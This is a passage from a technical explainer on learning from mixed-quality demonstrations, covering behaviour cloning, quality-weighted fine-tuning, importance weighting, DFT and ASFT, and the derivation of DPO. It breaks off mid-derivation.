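With 200 expert demonstrations, more than 80% of the questions have none, and adding demonstrations from people who are nearly as good reduces the gap to the expert by almost two thirds. With 5,000 expert demonstrations, adding demonstrations from the same people makes the gap about 27 times as large. Demonstrators who score only 1/3 do worse than guessing, so adding their answers never helps here.

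Li and colleagues gave the learner a single expert trajectory for each of four simulated robots that had to run. On a scale where random actions score 0% and the expert 100%, behaviour cloning on that trajectory alone averaged 38%. Adding a million samples recorded while another agent was learning the task raised the score to 92%. That agent soon reached the expert's level, so most of the added data was nearly as good as the expert's.

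In another test, the added data consisted of 10 clean expert trajectories and 5 in which random actions replaced the expert's. The average score was 35%, slightly below that of the single trajectory. Pooling raised the return on two of the robots and lowered it sharply on the other two. On five Atari games, adding data from a learning agent raised the score from 32% to 50%, while adding data with corrupted actions lowered it to 27%.

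Li and colleagues also tested image classification, which is imitation with a horizon of one. The "expert" images were all in one style, such as sketches, and the added images showed the same ten kinds of objects in five other styles. Pooling the two sets lowered average accuracy from 84.1% to 83.6%. The added images had correct labels, so the formula for the data policy does not explain this small loss. A classifier with limited capacity may have lost some accuracy on one style by fitting the others.

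Robotics developers often weight each dataset by hand, a practice called co-training. The weight α on the good dataset then takes the place of η, and any α below 1 leaves some of the poorer behaviour in the policy. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens even with the best choice of weights. In its tests, co-training performance levelled off as the researchers added more data from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of 2.4 million robot episodes of varying quality. A method that learned only selected features of the poorer data kept improving, which suggests that the data still contained something useful.

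### Mixed operators in robot imitation

Guo and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of mixed human demonstrators, in robomimic experiments that compared operators with different levels of experience. For the Square task, they trained 768 policies on datasets of 12 to 100 demonstrations, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% from the Worse operators. They ran training 12 or 24 times for each combination of dataset size and mixture, then calculated how many demonstrations each mixture needed to match the success rate of a dataset from the Better operators.

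With a 25-second limit, a dataset from the Worse operators had to be 1.55 times as large. With a 100-second limit, it had to be 1.11 times as large. On the Can task, the ratio fell less, from 1.88 to 1.61.

If each Worse demonstration were worth 1/1.55 of a Better one regardless of what it was mixed with, a half-and-half dataset for Square would have to be 1.22 times as large as an all-Better one to match it. It needed 13% more demonstrations than that. This excess was nearly the same at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. It also remained when training drew every demonstration equally often, so the greater length of the Worse demonstrations did not cause it. On Can, the excess was 9%.

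The formula for the data policy does not predict an excess because it describes a learner with unlimited data that can represent the mixture exactly. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations is far from that. Disagreement between demonstrators seems to make the data harder to learn from, whatever their skill. Even with two Better operators, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high after training on 40 demonstrations from one of them as after training on 40 from both.

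Differences in speed may explain part of this. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that operators who move at different speeds give a policy conflicting targets for the same situation, and that removing this difference improved performance substantially. This correction does not suit tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

Operators also differ in the paths they take. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) describes experiments that varied the shapes of the demonstrated movements, including tests on a real arm with three people and 100 demonstrations per condition. In simulation, success often rose and then fell as the movements became more varied. The fall began earlier when the policy had already mastered the task.

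Worse demonstrations that a team already has can still be worth keeping. Guo and colleagues found that adding Worse demonstrations to an equal number of Better ones raised success at all four dataset sizes they tested. On Square with the 25-second limit, adding 40 Worse demonstrations raised success as much as adding about 18 Better ones. The measurements cover only four operators and two simulated tasks, so the number of Worse demonstrations needed to match one Better one may be different for other teams.

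### Sampling at low temperature

The model in the running example gets a return of 0.6 when it samples answers with the probabilities it has learned. Developers can change these probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T. Usually, each probability is raised to the power 1/T and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. The probabilities stay the same at T = 1, and as T approaches 0, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1.

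| Temperature | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.0001 | 0.006 | 0.994 |

Sampling at low temperature closes almost the whole gap here without any information about quality, because the good answer happens to be the most common. That holds only while experts supply more than a quarter of the data. If their share falls to 10%, the good, mediocre and bad answers have probabilities 0.25, 0.3 and 0.45. Ordinary sampling then has an expected reward of 0.4, while always choosing the most probable answer gives a reward of zero because that answer is the bad one.

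An early study of this effect, *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), trained chess models on the moves of online games, with no information about the players' ratings. Each model saw only games between players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass the players they learned from.

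The improvement came mostly from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, sampling at a low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and if different players make different mistakes, the vote removes those mistakes.

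A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The players in its training games varied less in the moves they chose from common positions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with random errors added, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player with such errors. Stronger players may share the same misunderstandings, which a vote cannot correct.

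Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the role of independent errors. They invented a set of facts and simulated 100 writers, each of whom knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. GPT-2, a small language model, was trained on their texts and answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable next token. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the writers' 20%. Choosing the most probable token works because about 20 writers agree on each true answer, while the other 80 spread their wrong answers over many alternatives. It helps less with real errors, because people who don't know a subject often share the same misconception.

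Voting over tokens also differs from voting over answers. If the good answer in the running example has ten equally common wordings, each with a different first token, every wording has probability 0.05. A bad answer with a single wording has probability 0.3, so the model will output it at low temperature even though the good answer is more common overall.

### When the context identifies the demonstrator

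Even at a temperature of 1, a model can do better than any of its demonstrators if each of them mostly answers questions in their own field. Suppose two groups of demonstrators each get a return of 1 in their own field and 1/3 in the other's, and test questions come equally from both fields. Each group's average return is 2/3. If each group supplies half the training answers in each field, the model's average return is also 2/3. If each group supplies 90% of the answers in its own field, the model's average return rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.93.

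Abreu and colleagues give a necessary condition for two demonstrators. The difference between their rewards on a prompt, multiplied by the difference between their shares of the data on that prompt, must be positive on average. This means that the better demonstrator on a topic also tends to write more of the data on it.

The beginning of an answer may also indicate which kind of demonstrator is writing. Suppose that in the running example, 90% of expert answers open with a definition, compared with 10% of the other demonstrators' answers. After such an opening, the probability that an expert is writing rises from 0.4 to 0.86. A model that has learned this pattern then has an average return of 0.90, compared with only 0.38 after any other opening. If the model writes its own openings, it starts with a definition 42% of the time, and its average return is still 0.6. Learning to distinguish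 the demonstrators raises the return only if someone uses the distinction, for example by starting the model's answer with a definition.

There is evidence from chess that models learn to distinguish stronger players from weaker ones. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) trained a language model only to predict the text of games. A simple classifier could then use the model's internal activations to separate players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, and it did much better than a classifier applied to an untrained model. This shows that the activations contain information about skill, but not how much that information affects the model's moves.

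Labelling the demonstrators in a dataset lets a model separate them explicitly. Maia-2, a chess model described in *Playing Dumb* (2026), takes the player's rating as an input, grouped into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. A single set of weights imitates play at every level, including the mistakes, and the user chooses the level. An SFT model trained on answers labelled in this way would learn from everyone's demonstrations and could imitate the experts when given their label.

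### When the record omits what the demonstrator used

Missing information can make imitation worse than the demonstrators' average. In an example from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a driver decides whether to accelerate after seeing the tail light of the car in front. The learner has only drone footage that doesn't show the light. Behaviour cloning randomly accelerates half the time, even though the driver always had a good reason for the choice.

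Real robots can have the same problem. If a person already knows where an object is and reaches for it with the correct arm, the recording may not show why they chose that arm. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports that policies trained on such recordings chose the correct arm 50% of the time, no better than chance. When the demonstrators first searched for the object on camera, the policies chose correctly every time.

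The averaging result can also fail when the learner's input omits history. Suppose a task has two steps and earns 1 point only if both are correct. Experts, who supply 40% of the data, do both correctly, and the others do both wrongly. If the learner's input at the second step does not include what it did at the first, it gets each step right with probability 0.4, independently. It succeeds in 16% of attempts, while the demonstrators succeed in 40%. With ten such steps, it would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. The averaging proof does not apply because the reward depends on earlier actions that are missing from the learner's input.

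Adding the history to the learner's input solves this two-step problem but can create another. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, simulated a game in which one of five levers is correct in each episode. The expert knows the correct lever and usually pulls it, while the learner has to work it out from unreliable feedback after each pull. In the expert's demonstrations, the last lever pulled is a very good guide to the correct one, so behaviour cloning learns to repeat it. But the learner's own first pull is a guess, and in some versions of the game it kept pulling the same lever for 2,000 steps and was right in only one episode out of five.

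Small changes in the expert's error rate or in how reliable the feedback was could make offline cloning fail where it had succeeded. An imitator that learned by interacting with the game did not treat its own pulls as evidence of what the expert knew, and it matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Offline cloning worked in a wider range of conditions when the expert made more mistakes. The demonstrations then included more of the wrong pulls the learner would make, and what the expert did after them.

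## Weighting demonstrations by quality

Plain SFT converges to the data policy because the loss weights every demonstration equally. Giving good demonstrations more weight produces a better policy from the same dataset. The weights can come from scores, from knowing which demonstrations experts supplied, or from the model being trained. Some of these sources are much more informative about quality than others.

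### Filtering and weighting by known scores

Quality-weighted SFT multiplies each demonstration's term in the loss by a weight w, which is zero or positive:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σ w(xᵢ, yᵢ) log π(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Doubling an answer's weight has the same effect as including the answer twice. With unlimited demonstrations and a model that can represent any policy, the loss is therefore lowest at

π(y | x) = p(y | x) w(x, y) / Z(x),

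where p is the data policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1.

Filtering gives a weight of 1 to answers whose reward reaches a threshold and 0 to all others. Reward weighting uses the reward r as the weight. Exponential weighting uses exp(r/β), where a smaller β favours high rewards more strongly. The table shows all three methods applied to the running example.

| Weight | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Return |
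|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (plain SFT) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.600 |
| Keep rewards of 0.5 or more | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.857 |
| Keep rewards of 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.917 |
| exp(r/β), β = 1 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.766 |
| exp(r/β), β = 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.980 |

Filtering for the good answer reaches the expert's return, but a high threshold can remove every answer to a hard question if none of them meets it. Keeping the best available answer to each question avoids this, and exponential weighting approaches that rule as β approaches 0. For any β, exponential weighting gives the policy that maximizes return minus β times its KL divergence from the data policy. DPO starts from the same formula.

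A weight shared by all answers to a prompt cancels in Z(x), so weighting changes the ideal solution only when answers to the same prompt have different weights. But a neural network shares its parameters across prompts, so a common weight still affects how well it fits one prompt compared with another.

### A lower bound on the return

Real models do not reach the ideal solution, so it matters whether partial progress on the weighted loss also raises the return. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) answer this with a lower bound in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*. Their method, ReFit, applies reward-weighted SFT to whole conversations, each with a single score.

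The derivation begins by writing the return of a policy π as an average over the data policy's answers:

V(π) = Σ p(y) r(y) · π(y)/p(y).

Let u be the ratio π(y)/p(y). For every positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. If no reward is negative, multiplying both sides by r(y) and averaging preserves the inequality:

V(π) ≥ V(data policy) + Σ p(y) r(y) log( π(y)/p(y) ).

The sum on the right is the negative of the reward-weighted loss, plus a term that is constant in π, so minimising the loss maximises the bound. At the data policy, every logarithm is zero, so the bound equals the data policy's return. Any policy with a higher bound must therefore have a higher return than the data policy. In the running example, reward weighting raises the bound from 0.6 to 0.837, and the actual return is 0.917.

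The guarantee covers only comparisons with the data policy. Mukherjee and colleagues write more broadly that a policy that improves the objective also improves the return, but this is false for some pairs of policies. In the running example, the expert never gives the mediocre answer. Because that answer has a positive reward, the expert's bound is minus infinity. Yet the expert's return is 1, which is higher than the return of the policy with the highest bound.

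The same argument covers filtering if an answer that passes counts as 1 and any other as 0. On this basis, *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) interprets SFT on selected demonstrations as maximising a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. Conversely, *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) presents reinforcement learning as supervised learning on improved data.

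For a filter, the bound applies to the chance of passing the filter, which can differ from the average return when luck affects the outcome. Suppose demonstrators choose equally often between a safe action that always earns 0.8 and a gamble that earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. Their average return is 0.65. A filter that keeps only demonstrations with a reward of 1 removes every safe action, so the resulting policy always gambles and averages 0.5. Weighting demonstrations by reward produces a policy that chooses the safe action more often than the demonstrators did and averages 0.68.

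### The zero point of the reward scale

Adding 9 to every reward in the running example doesn't change which policy is best. But the reward weights become 10, 9.5 and 9, which are nearly equal, so the trained policy stays close to the data policy. Its return on the original scale is only 0.62.

For a single prompt, reward weighting raises the return by the variance of the rewards divided by their mean. Here the variance is 0.19 and the mean is 0.6, so the gain is 0.317. Adding 9 to every reward raises the mean to 9.6 and reduces the gain to 0.02. The same addition has no effect on exponential weighting, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor. Multiplying all rewards by a constant does affect exponential weighting, in the same way as changing β.

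Mukherjee and colleagues describe a related problem with rewards between 9 and 10. The large value common to all of them inflates the gradient and makes it noisier. Their second method, SWiFt, standardises the rewards across several answers to the same prompt. It weights each answer by (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, so adding 9 to every reward does not change the weights. The method needs more than one answer per prompt, and Mukherjee and colleagues generated three conversations for each question.

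Standardised rewards average zero, so some are always negative unless all the rewards are equal. In the running example, the weights become 0.92 for the good answer, −0.23 for the mediocre one and −1.38 for the bad one. Training then lowers the probability of the mediocre and bad answers. But multiplying u ≥ 1 + log u by a negative number reverses the inequality, so the objective is no longer a lower bound.

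As a result, a policy can score higher on the objective but earn a lower return. For example, a policy might give the mediocre answer 0.1% of the time and split the rest evenly between the good and bad answers. Its standardised objective is 0.285, compared with 0.253 for the data policy, but its return is 0.5 instead of 0.6. Pushing the mediocre answer's probability closer to zero would raise the objective without limit.

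Mukherjee and colleagues prove a limit on the difference between the objective and the expected standardised reward, rather than a lower bound. The limit contains the largest value of u − 1 − log u, which is zero when the policy equals the data policy and grows without bound as the probability of any answer approaches zero. Small updates are therefore much safer, and at the data policy the gradient of the weighted objective exactly equals the gradient of the expected standardised reward, whatever the signs of the weights. SWiFt makes a single pass through the data by default, which helps keep the model near its starting point. It was the most accurate method in 7 of 12 tests.

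Subtracting the lowest reward instead of the mean would keep every weight at zero or above, and the original bound would still hold. In the example with 9 added, this restores the return of 0.917.

### Finding expert-like demonstrations without scores

Many datasets have no scores, but a developer may know that experts supplied a small part of the data. Li and colleagues use this knowledge in importance-sampling-weighted behaviour cloning (ISW-BC). The method estimates how much more often the expert takes an action in a situation than the pooled demonstrators do, and uses that ratio as the weight.

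First, ISW-BC trains a classifier to distinguish the expert dataset from the pooled dataset, which includes the expert demonstrations a second time. For a situation s and action a, let d_E(s, a) be the frequency in the expert's data and d_U(s, a) the frequency in the pool. With unlimited data, the best classifier outputs

c(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / ( d_E(s, a) + d_U(s, a) ).

The second step converts this output to a density ratio:

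w(s, a) = c(s, a) / ( 1 − c(s, a) ) = d_E(s, a) / d_U(s, a).

Finally, ISW-BC runs weighted SFT on the pooled data and can drop samples whose weight is below a cut-off δ. Since d_U × w = d_E, the weighted pool has the same frequencies as the expert's data.

In the running example, the good answer has frequency 1 among the experts and 0.5 in the pool, so the classifier's output for it is 2/3 and its weight is 2. The other two answers have a weight of zero, so the learned policy scores 1. Training uses all 50 good answers, not only the 40 from experts. The weights depend on which answers experts give, not on whether those answers are good, so the method would also copy an expert's habitual mistake.

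#### When the classifier has to generalise

If the classifier is a table with a separate entry for each pair of situation and action, a correct action that appears only in the supplementary data has an expert frequency of zero, so its weight is zero. Li and colleagues prove that ISW-BC with such a classifier and no cut-off learns the same policy as behaviour cloning on the expert data alone. The supplementary data helps only if the classifier can recognise expert-like behaviour in situations the expert dataset does not cover.

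If it can, the expected gap to the expert is of order

|S|H² / ( N_E + N_S/μ ),

where N_E and N_S are the numbers of expert and supplementary demonstrations. The coefficient μ is the largest ratio between how often the expert and the other demonstrators take the expert's action in a given situation. In the running example μ is 6, because the others give the good answer one time in six. Their 60 demonstrations therefore count as 10 expert ones. Unlike the bound for plain SFT on pooled data, this one has no term for the difference in skill between the two groups.

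In the version of the example with 1,000 questions, 200 expert demonstrations and 1,800 others, perfect weights would add about 300 good answers from the other demonstrators. This would reduce the expected gap to 0.30, compared with 0.41 for SFT on the expert data alone.

These results need strong conditions. In every situation the expert reaches, the other demonstrators must sometimes act as the expert does, or μ is infinite. The classifier's input features must allow a linear rule to separate expert-like samples from the rest. The trained classifier must find such a separation even though expert-like samples in the supplementary data carry the same "pool" label as the bad ones. The proof also assumes a suitable value of δ. Li and colleagues give no method for finding good features, but their experiments used neural networks and worked with δ = 0.

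#### Results on robots, games and images

The clearest test comes from the robot experiments in which random actions had corrupted 5 of the 15 added trajectories. ISW-BC averaged 69%, compared with 38% for SFT on the single expert trajectory and 35% for SFT on the pool. Two earlier weighting methods, DemoDICE and DWBC, averaged 49% and 62%. ISW-BC had the highest return on only two of the four robots, and its lead in the average came mostly from a large improvement on one robot, HalfCheetah.

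Weighting helped little when the added data came from an agent that soon reached the expert's level. ISW-BC averaged 94% and plain pooling 92%. DWBC fell to 44%, which suggests that it discarded much useful data. On Atari games with corrupted actions, ISW-BC scored 36%, four points above SFT on the expert data alone. In the image test, ISW-BC raised average accuracy from 84.1% to 85.2%, with gains in five of the six styles.

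Other robotics methods change where the weight comes from. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) write several of them as one weighted loss, where the weight may be a classifier's output, an estimate of how much better an action is than the alternatives, or the demonstrator's estimated expertise in the current situation.

Without expert labels, a method needs some other assumption about which demonstrators to trust. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) trains a classifier to assign provisional labels to the data and assumes that experts supplied more than half of the demonstrations. The running example does not meet this assumption because experts supplied only 40% of its demonstrations.

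### Weights from the model's own probabilities

Another family of methods uses neither scores nor labels and takes the weights from the model being trained. Qin and Springenberg derive one such method, importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), from the lower bound on the return. The bound still holds if any distribution q replaces the data policy p, and it then equals the return at π = q. Because the demonstrations still come from p, the loss multiplies each answer's reward by q(y)/p(y).

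If q is a recent copy of the model, the bound is accurate near the current model, and training can keep improving the model. With true rewards and exact ratios, repeated rounds on the running example give returns of 0.917, 0.955 and 0.976, approaching 1. Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems.

The improvement in this calculation comes from the rewards. If every demonstration counts as a success, which is the usual assumption for a curated dataset without scores, the weighted loss is lowest when the model matches q, so weighting doesn't change the ideal model. Qin and Springenberg also extend their method to data with quality scores, and only that version uses information about which demonstrations are better.

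#### Favouring the commonest answer

*Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021), a robotics paper, weights each demonstrated action by its probability under the previous round's policy. In a tabular problem where the data policy gives an answer probability p, the first round makes that answer's probability proportional to p², the second to p³, and so on. The first round raises the return in the running example from 0.60 to 0.71, exactly as sampling from the data policy at a temperature of 0.5 does. If experts supply only 10% of the data, the bad answer is the most common, and the same round lowers the return from 0.40 to 0.30.

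Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) brings a similar weight to language models. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start by rewriting the SFT gradient as if the model had sampled its own answers. The rewritten gradient contains a reward of 1 for matching the demonstration and a factor of 1/π(y | x). If the model gives a demonstrated answer probability 0.01, the factor is 100. Wu and colleagues blame this factor for unstable training and poor generalisation, and they cancel it by multiplying the loss by the model's probability:

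L_DFT(π) = −(1/N) Σ w(xᵢ, yᵢ) log π(yᵢ | xᵢ), with w(x, y) = π(y | x).

Training treats w as a constant when it calculates the gradient and recalculates it after every update.

The effect on mixed data follows from one line of calculus. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so multiplying by π leaves just the gradient of π. DFT therefore increases

Σ p(y) π(y),

which is the chance that an answer drawn from the model matches one drawn from the demonstrators. In the running example this is 0.5 π(good) + 0.2 π(mediocre) + 0.3 π(bad). The data policy scores 0.38, and always giving the good answer scores 0.5, the maximum. When experts supply 10% of the data, the maximum comes from always giving the bad answer. The factor that Wu and colleagues remove is what makes SFT reproduce the demonstrators' proportions. Without it, the commonest answer wins.

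In practice, DFT weights each token by its own probability, so answers compete at every token. As in low-temperature sampling, a good answer that can be worded in many ways can lose its lead because its probability is split among the wordings. Weighting whole answers does not work well either, because the probability of a long answer is tiny. In a test by Wu and colleagues, whole-answer weighting left a model's average mathematics score at 15.8%, compared with 15.9% for the base model, while token weighting raised it to 31.6%.

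#### What DFT improves and what it damages

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, reached that 31.6% after DFT on 100,000 worked solutions, compared with 18.0% after plain SFT on the same solutions. DFT also beat SFT on the four other models in the main mathematics test and on most measures of code generation.

All mathematics scores are averages over answers sampled at temperature 1. Since DFT sharpens the model's probabilities much as a lower temperature does, some of its advantage may come from making the model less random. Comparing DFT with the SFT model sampled at a low temperature would separate this effect from better reasoning. After DFT, the least probable tokens in the training data were mostly punctuation and common words such as "the" and "let", which suggests the method suppresses variation in wording.

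The mathematics solutions were also not a deliberate mixture of good and bad answers. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues had the model answer each question four times and kept the correct answers. The model scored 24.0% after plain SFT on these answers and 35.4% after DFT. The filter had already separated good answers from bad, so DFT's advantage came from making better use of the correct ones.

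DFT does badly when the demonstrations contain facts the model does not know. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, but DFT lowered it to 30.1%. DFT gives little weight to tokens the model considers unlikely, whether they come from a careless answer or a correct but unfamiliar one. If the model assigns a correct token a probability of 0.01, SFT pushes that token's score up 100 times as strongly as DFT does.

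Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, analyse this as drift. An answer that gains probability also gains weight, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. They prove that DFT's weights give a tighter lower bound than SFT's at a given point, although drift later loosens the bound. But their theorem assigns a reward of 1 to every demonstrated answer, so a tighter bound does not mean that the model prefers the good demonstrations.

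Their remedy, anchored SFT (ASFT), adds a penalty for moving away from the base model:

L_ASFT(π) = L_DFT(π) + λ KL(π_base ‖ π).

The penalty becomes infinite if π gives zero probability to an answer that the base model sometimes gives, so some probability always remains on the alternatives. The table shows the ideal solutions for the running example, with λ = 0.05 and a base model that gives each of the three answers equally often.

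| | Return, experts 40% of data | Return, experts 10% of data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| DFT | 1 | 0 |
| ASFT | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Reward weighting | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The anchor makes DFT's failure less severe but doesn't fix it. Reward weighting is the only method that improves on plain SFT in both columns, because it is the only one that uses the scores.

The anchor is more useful when the demonstrations are correct but unfamiliar. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions and measured its average accuracy on three medical tests. The base model scored 31.4%, SFT about 33%, iw-SFT 33.0% and ASFT 42.0%. DFT scored 29.2% in one comparison and 26.0% in another. With 100,000 questions, DFT scored 38.1%, above SFT's 35.7% but below ASFT's 40.0%. In mathematics, ASFT scored higher than DFT with 10,000 and 100,000 examples and slightly lower with 30,000.

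ASFT needs the base model in memory during training, which raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes and training time by 24%. A version that trains only a small set of added parameters needed 41 gigabytes and scored 39.5%. iw-SFT took 8.3 hours in the same comparison, while SFT took about half an hour.

#### Changing the size of the updates

Some methods resemble quality weighting but mainly limit how fast the model changes. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2025) stops a token from contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 28% relative to a recent copy of the model. The same limit applies to good and bad demonstrations. After training on mathematics with this method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 73.0% on an instruction-following test, close to its original 73.9%. Plain SFT lowered that score to 54.4% but did one point better on mathematics.

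*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to questions the model cannot yet answer, which is nearly the reverse of DFT's emphasis. Each question's weight is 1 minus the model's success rate in two new attempts. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 57.4%, compared with 52.2% for SFT. All demonstrations for a question share the same weight, so it cancels in the tabular solution and cannot favour a good demonstration over a bad one. The method is also not offline, because it needs new attempts from the model.

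### Errors in the scores

A filter's value depends on both how often the scorer is right and how common good answers are. Suppose an automatic check passes 90% of good answers and 10% of all others. In the running example, 90% of the answers that pass are good, and the return is 0.92. If only 5% of the original answers were good, just 32% of those that passed the same check would be good. A filter's mistakes therefore do the most damage on hard questions, where good answers are rare and filtering is most needed.

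Random errors matter less for reward weighting. With enough data, the solution depends on the average weight of each answer, so errors that average to zero cancel out as long as the weights stay positive. Exponential weighting is more sensitive, because an overestimate raises the weight by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. If the scores of bad answers contain normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other scores are exact, the average weight of a bad answer is about 23 times too large at β = 0.2, and the return in the running example falls from 0.98 to 0.90.

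Systematic errors in the quality scores do not average out under any of these schemes. Mukherjee and colleagues trained on overall marks from GPT-4o, the language model they used as a judge. On one set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o gave the untrained model's conversations an average of 5.87 out of 10 and the ReFit model's 5.59, even though the untrained model answered 28% of the questions correctly and the ReFit model 71%. The marks also covered qualities such as reasoning and teaching value, so they need not match accuracy, but they would have been a poor basis for weighting if a developer wanted correct answers.

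### Lost data and missing answers

Unequal weights reduce the amount of data that effectively contributes to training. A common measure is the effective sample size,

N_eff = ( Σ wᵢ )² / Σ wᵢ²,

which equals N when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single demonstration dominates. Reward weighting leaves the 100 answers in the running example with an effective size of 65, and filtering for the good answer leaves 50.

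The loss can be much greater in a large dataset with widely varying scores. Suppose 10,000 demonstrations have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.3. Exponential weighting leaves an effective sample size of about 3,700 at β = 0.3 and about 1,050 at β = 0.2. A smaller β moves the ideal solution closer to the best answers, but the model has less data to learn from and covers fewer prompts well. The best β depends on the size of the dataset, and a developer with few demonstrations may do better with a larger β that keeps some mediocre answers.

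Weighting cannot add answers that the demonstrators never give, because the ideal solution multiplies the data policy by the weight, and a probability of zero stays at zero. A neural network might still produce such an answer by generalising from other prompts, but the weighted loss does not train it to do so. A single weight for a whole episode also cannot separate the good steps from the bad ones. That requires a weight for each step.

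Sagheb and Losey's method for robots, Counter-BC, lets a policy learn actions that nobody demonstrated. It assumes that a person who made a small error meant to show some nearby action, so it lets the policy choose any action within a set distance of the demonstrated one. Its loss favours policies that act confidently and consistently across the dataset. If several people hit an air-hockey puck slightly off centre in different directions, the policy can learn the central hit that none of them showed. Increasing the allowed distance accommodates less skilled teachers but lets the policy stray further from what they did. Counter-BC took about five times as long to train as behaviour cloning, and it suits tasks where numerically close actions are physically similar, as with robot joint speeds.

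## How DPO turns comparisons into a policy

Exponential weighting needs a score for every demonstration, but many datasets record only which of two answers a judge preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives a loss that trains a policy on such comparisons. With ideal data, this loss leads to the same policy as exponential weighting.

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually has three stages. Developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations, train a separate reward model to predict which answers judges prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's scores for the policy's new answers. DPO has the same goal as the last stage but doesn't use a reward model or new answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models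 that used DPO or one of its variants.

### The objective and its solution

For a prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π with the largest value of

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The first term is the expected reward. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, which is usually the SFT model, and the positive number β sets the size of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the answers for which the learned reward is accurate, and it preserves variety in the policy's answers.

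In the running example, let the data policy be the reference and set β = 1. The data policy then scores its full reward of 0.6, because its penalty is zero. The expert's reward is 1, but its KL divergence from the data policy is 0.69, so it scores only 0.31. The best policy lies between the two.

To find it, write out the KL divergence and put both terms under one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ].

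Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ).

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values in the denominator need not sum to 1. Call their total Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Dividing by it gives a proper policy,

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and the objective becomes

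J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ π\* ).

Only the last term depends on π. It is zero when π equals π\* and lowers the score otherwise, so π\* is the solution.

With β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the good, mediocre and bad answers by 2.72, 1.65 and 1. The products are 1.359, 0.330 and 0.300, and their total Z is 1.989. Dividing each product by Z gives new probabilities of 0.683, 0.166 and 0.151, for a return of 0.766. The penalised score is 0.69, better than the data policy's 0.6.

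We cannot apply the formula this way to a language model, because Z(x) sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens. RLHF therefore approaches π\* gradually, by sampling answers and scoring them.

### From the solution to a loss

DPO avoids Z(x) by solving the formula for the reward instead of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

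An answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the factor by which the ideal policy changes that answer's probability, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

The next step needs an assumption about the judges. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

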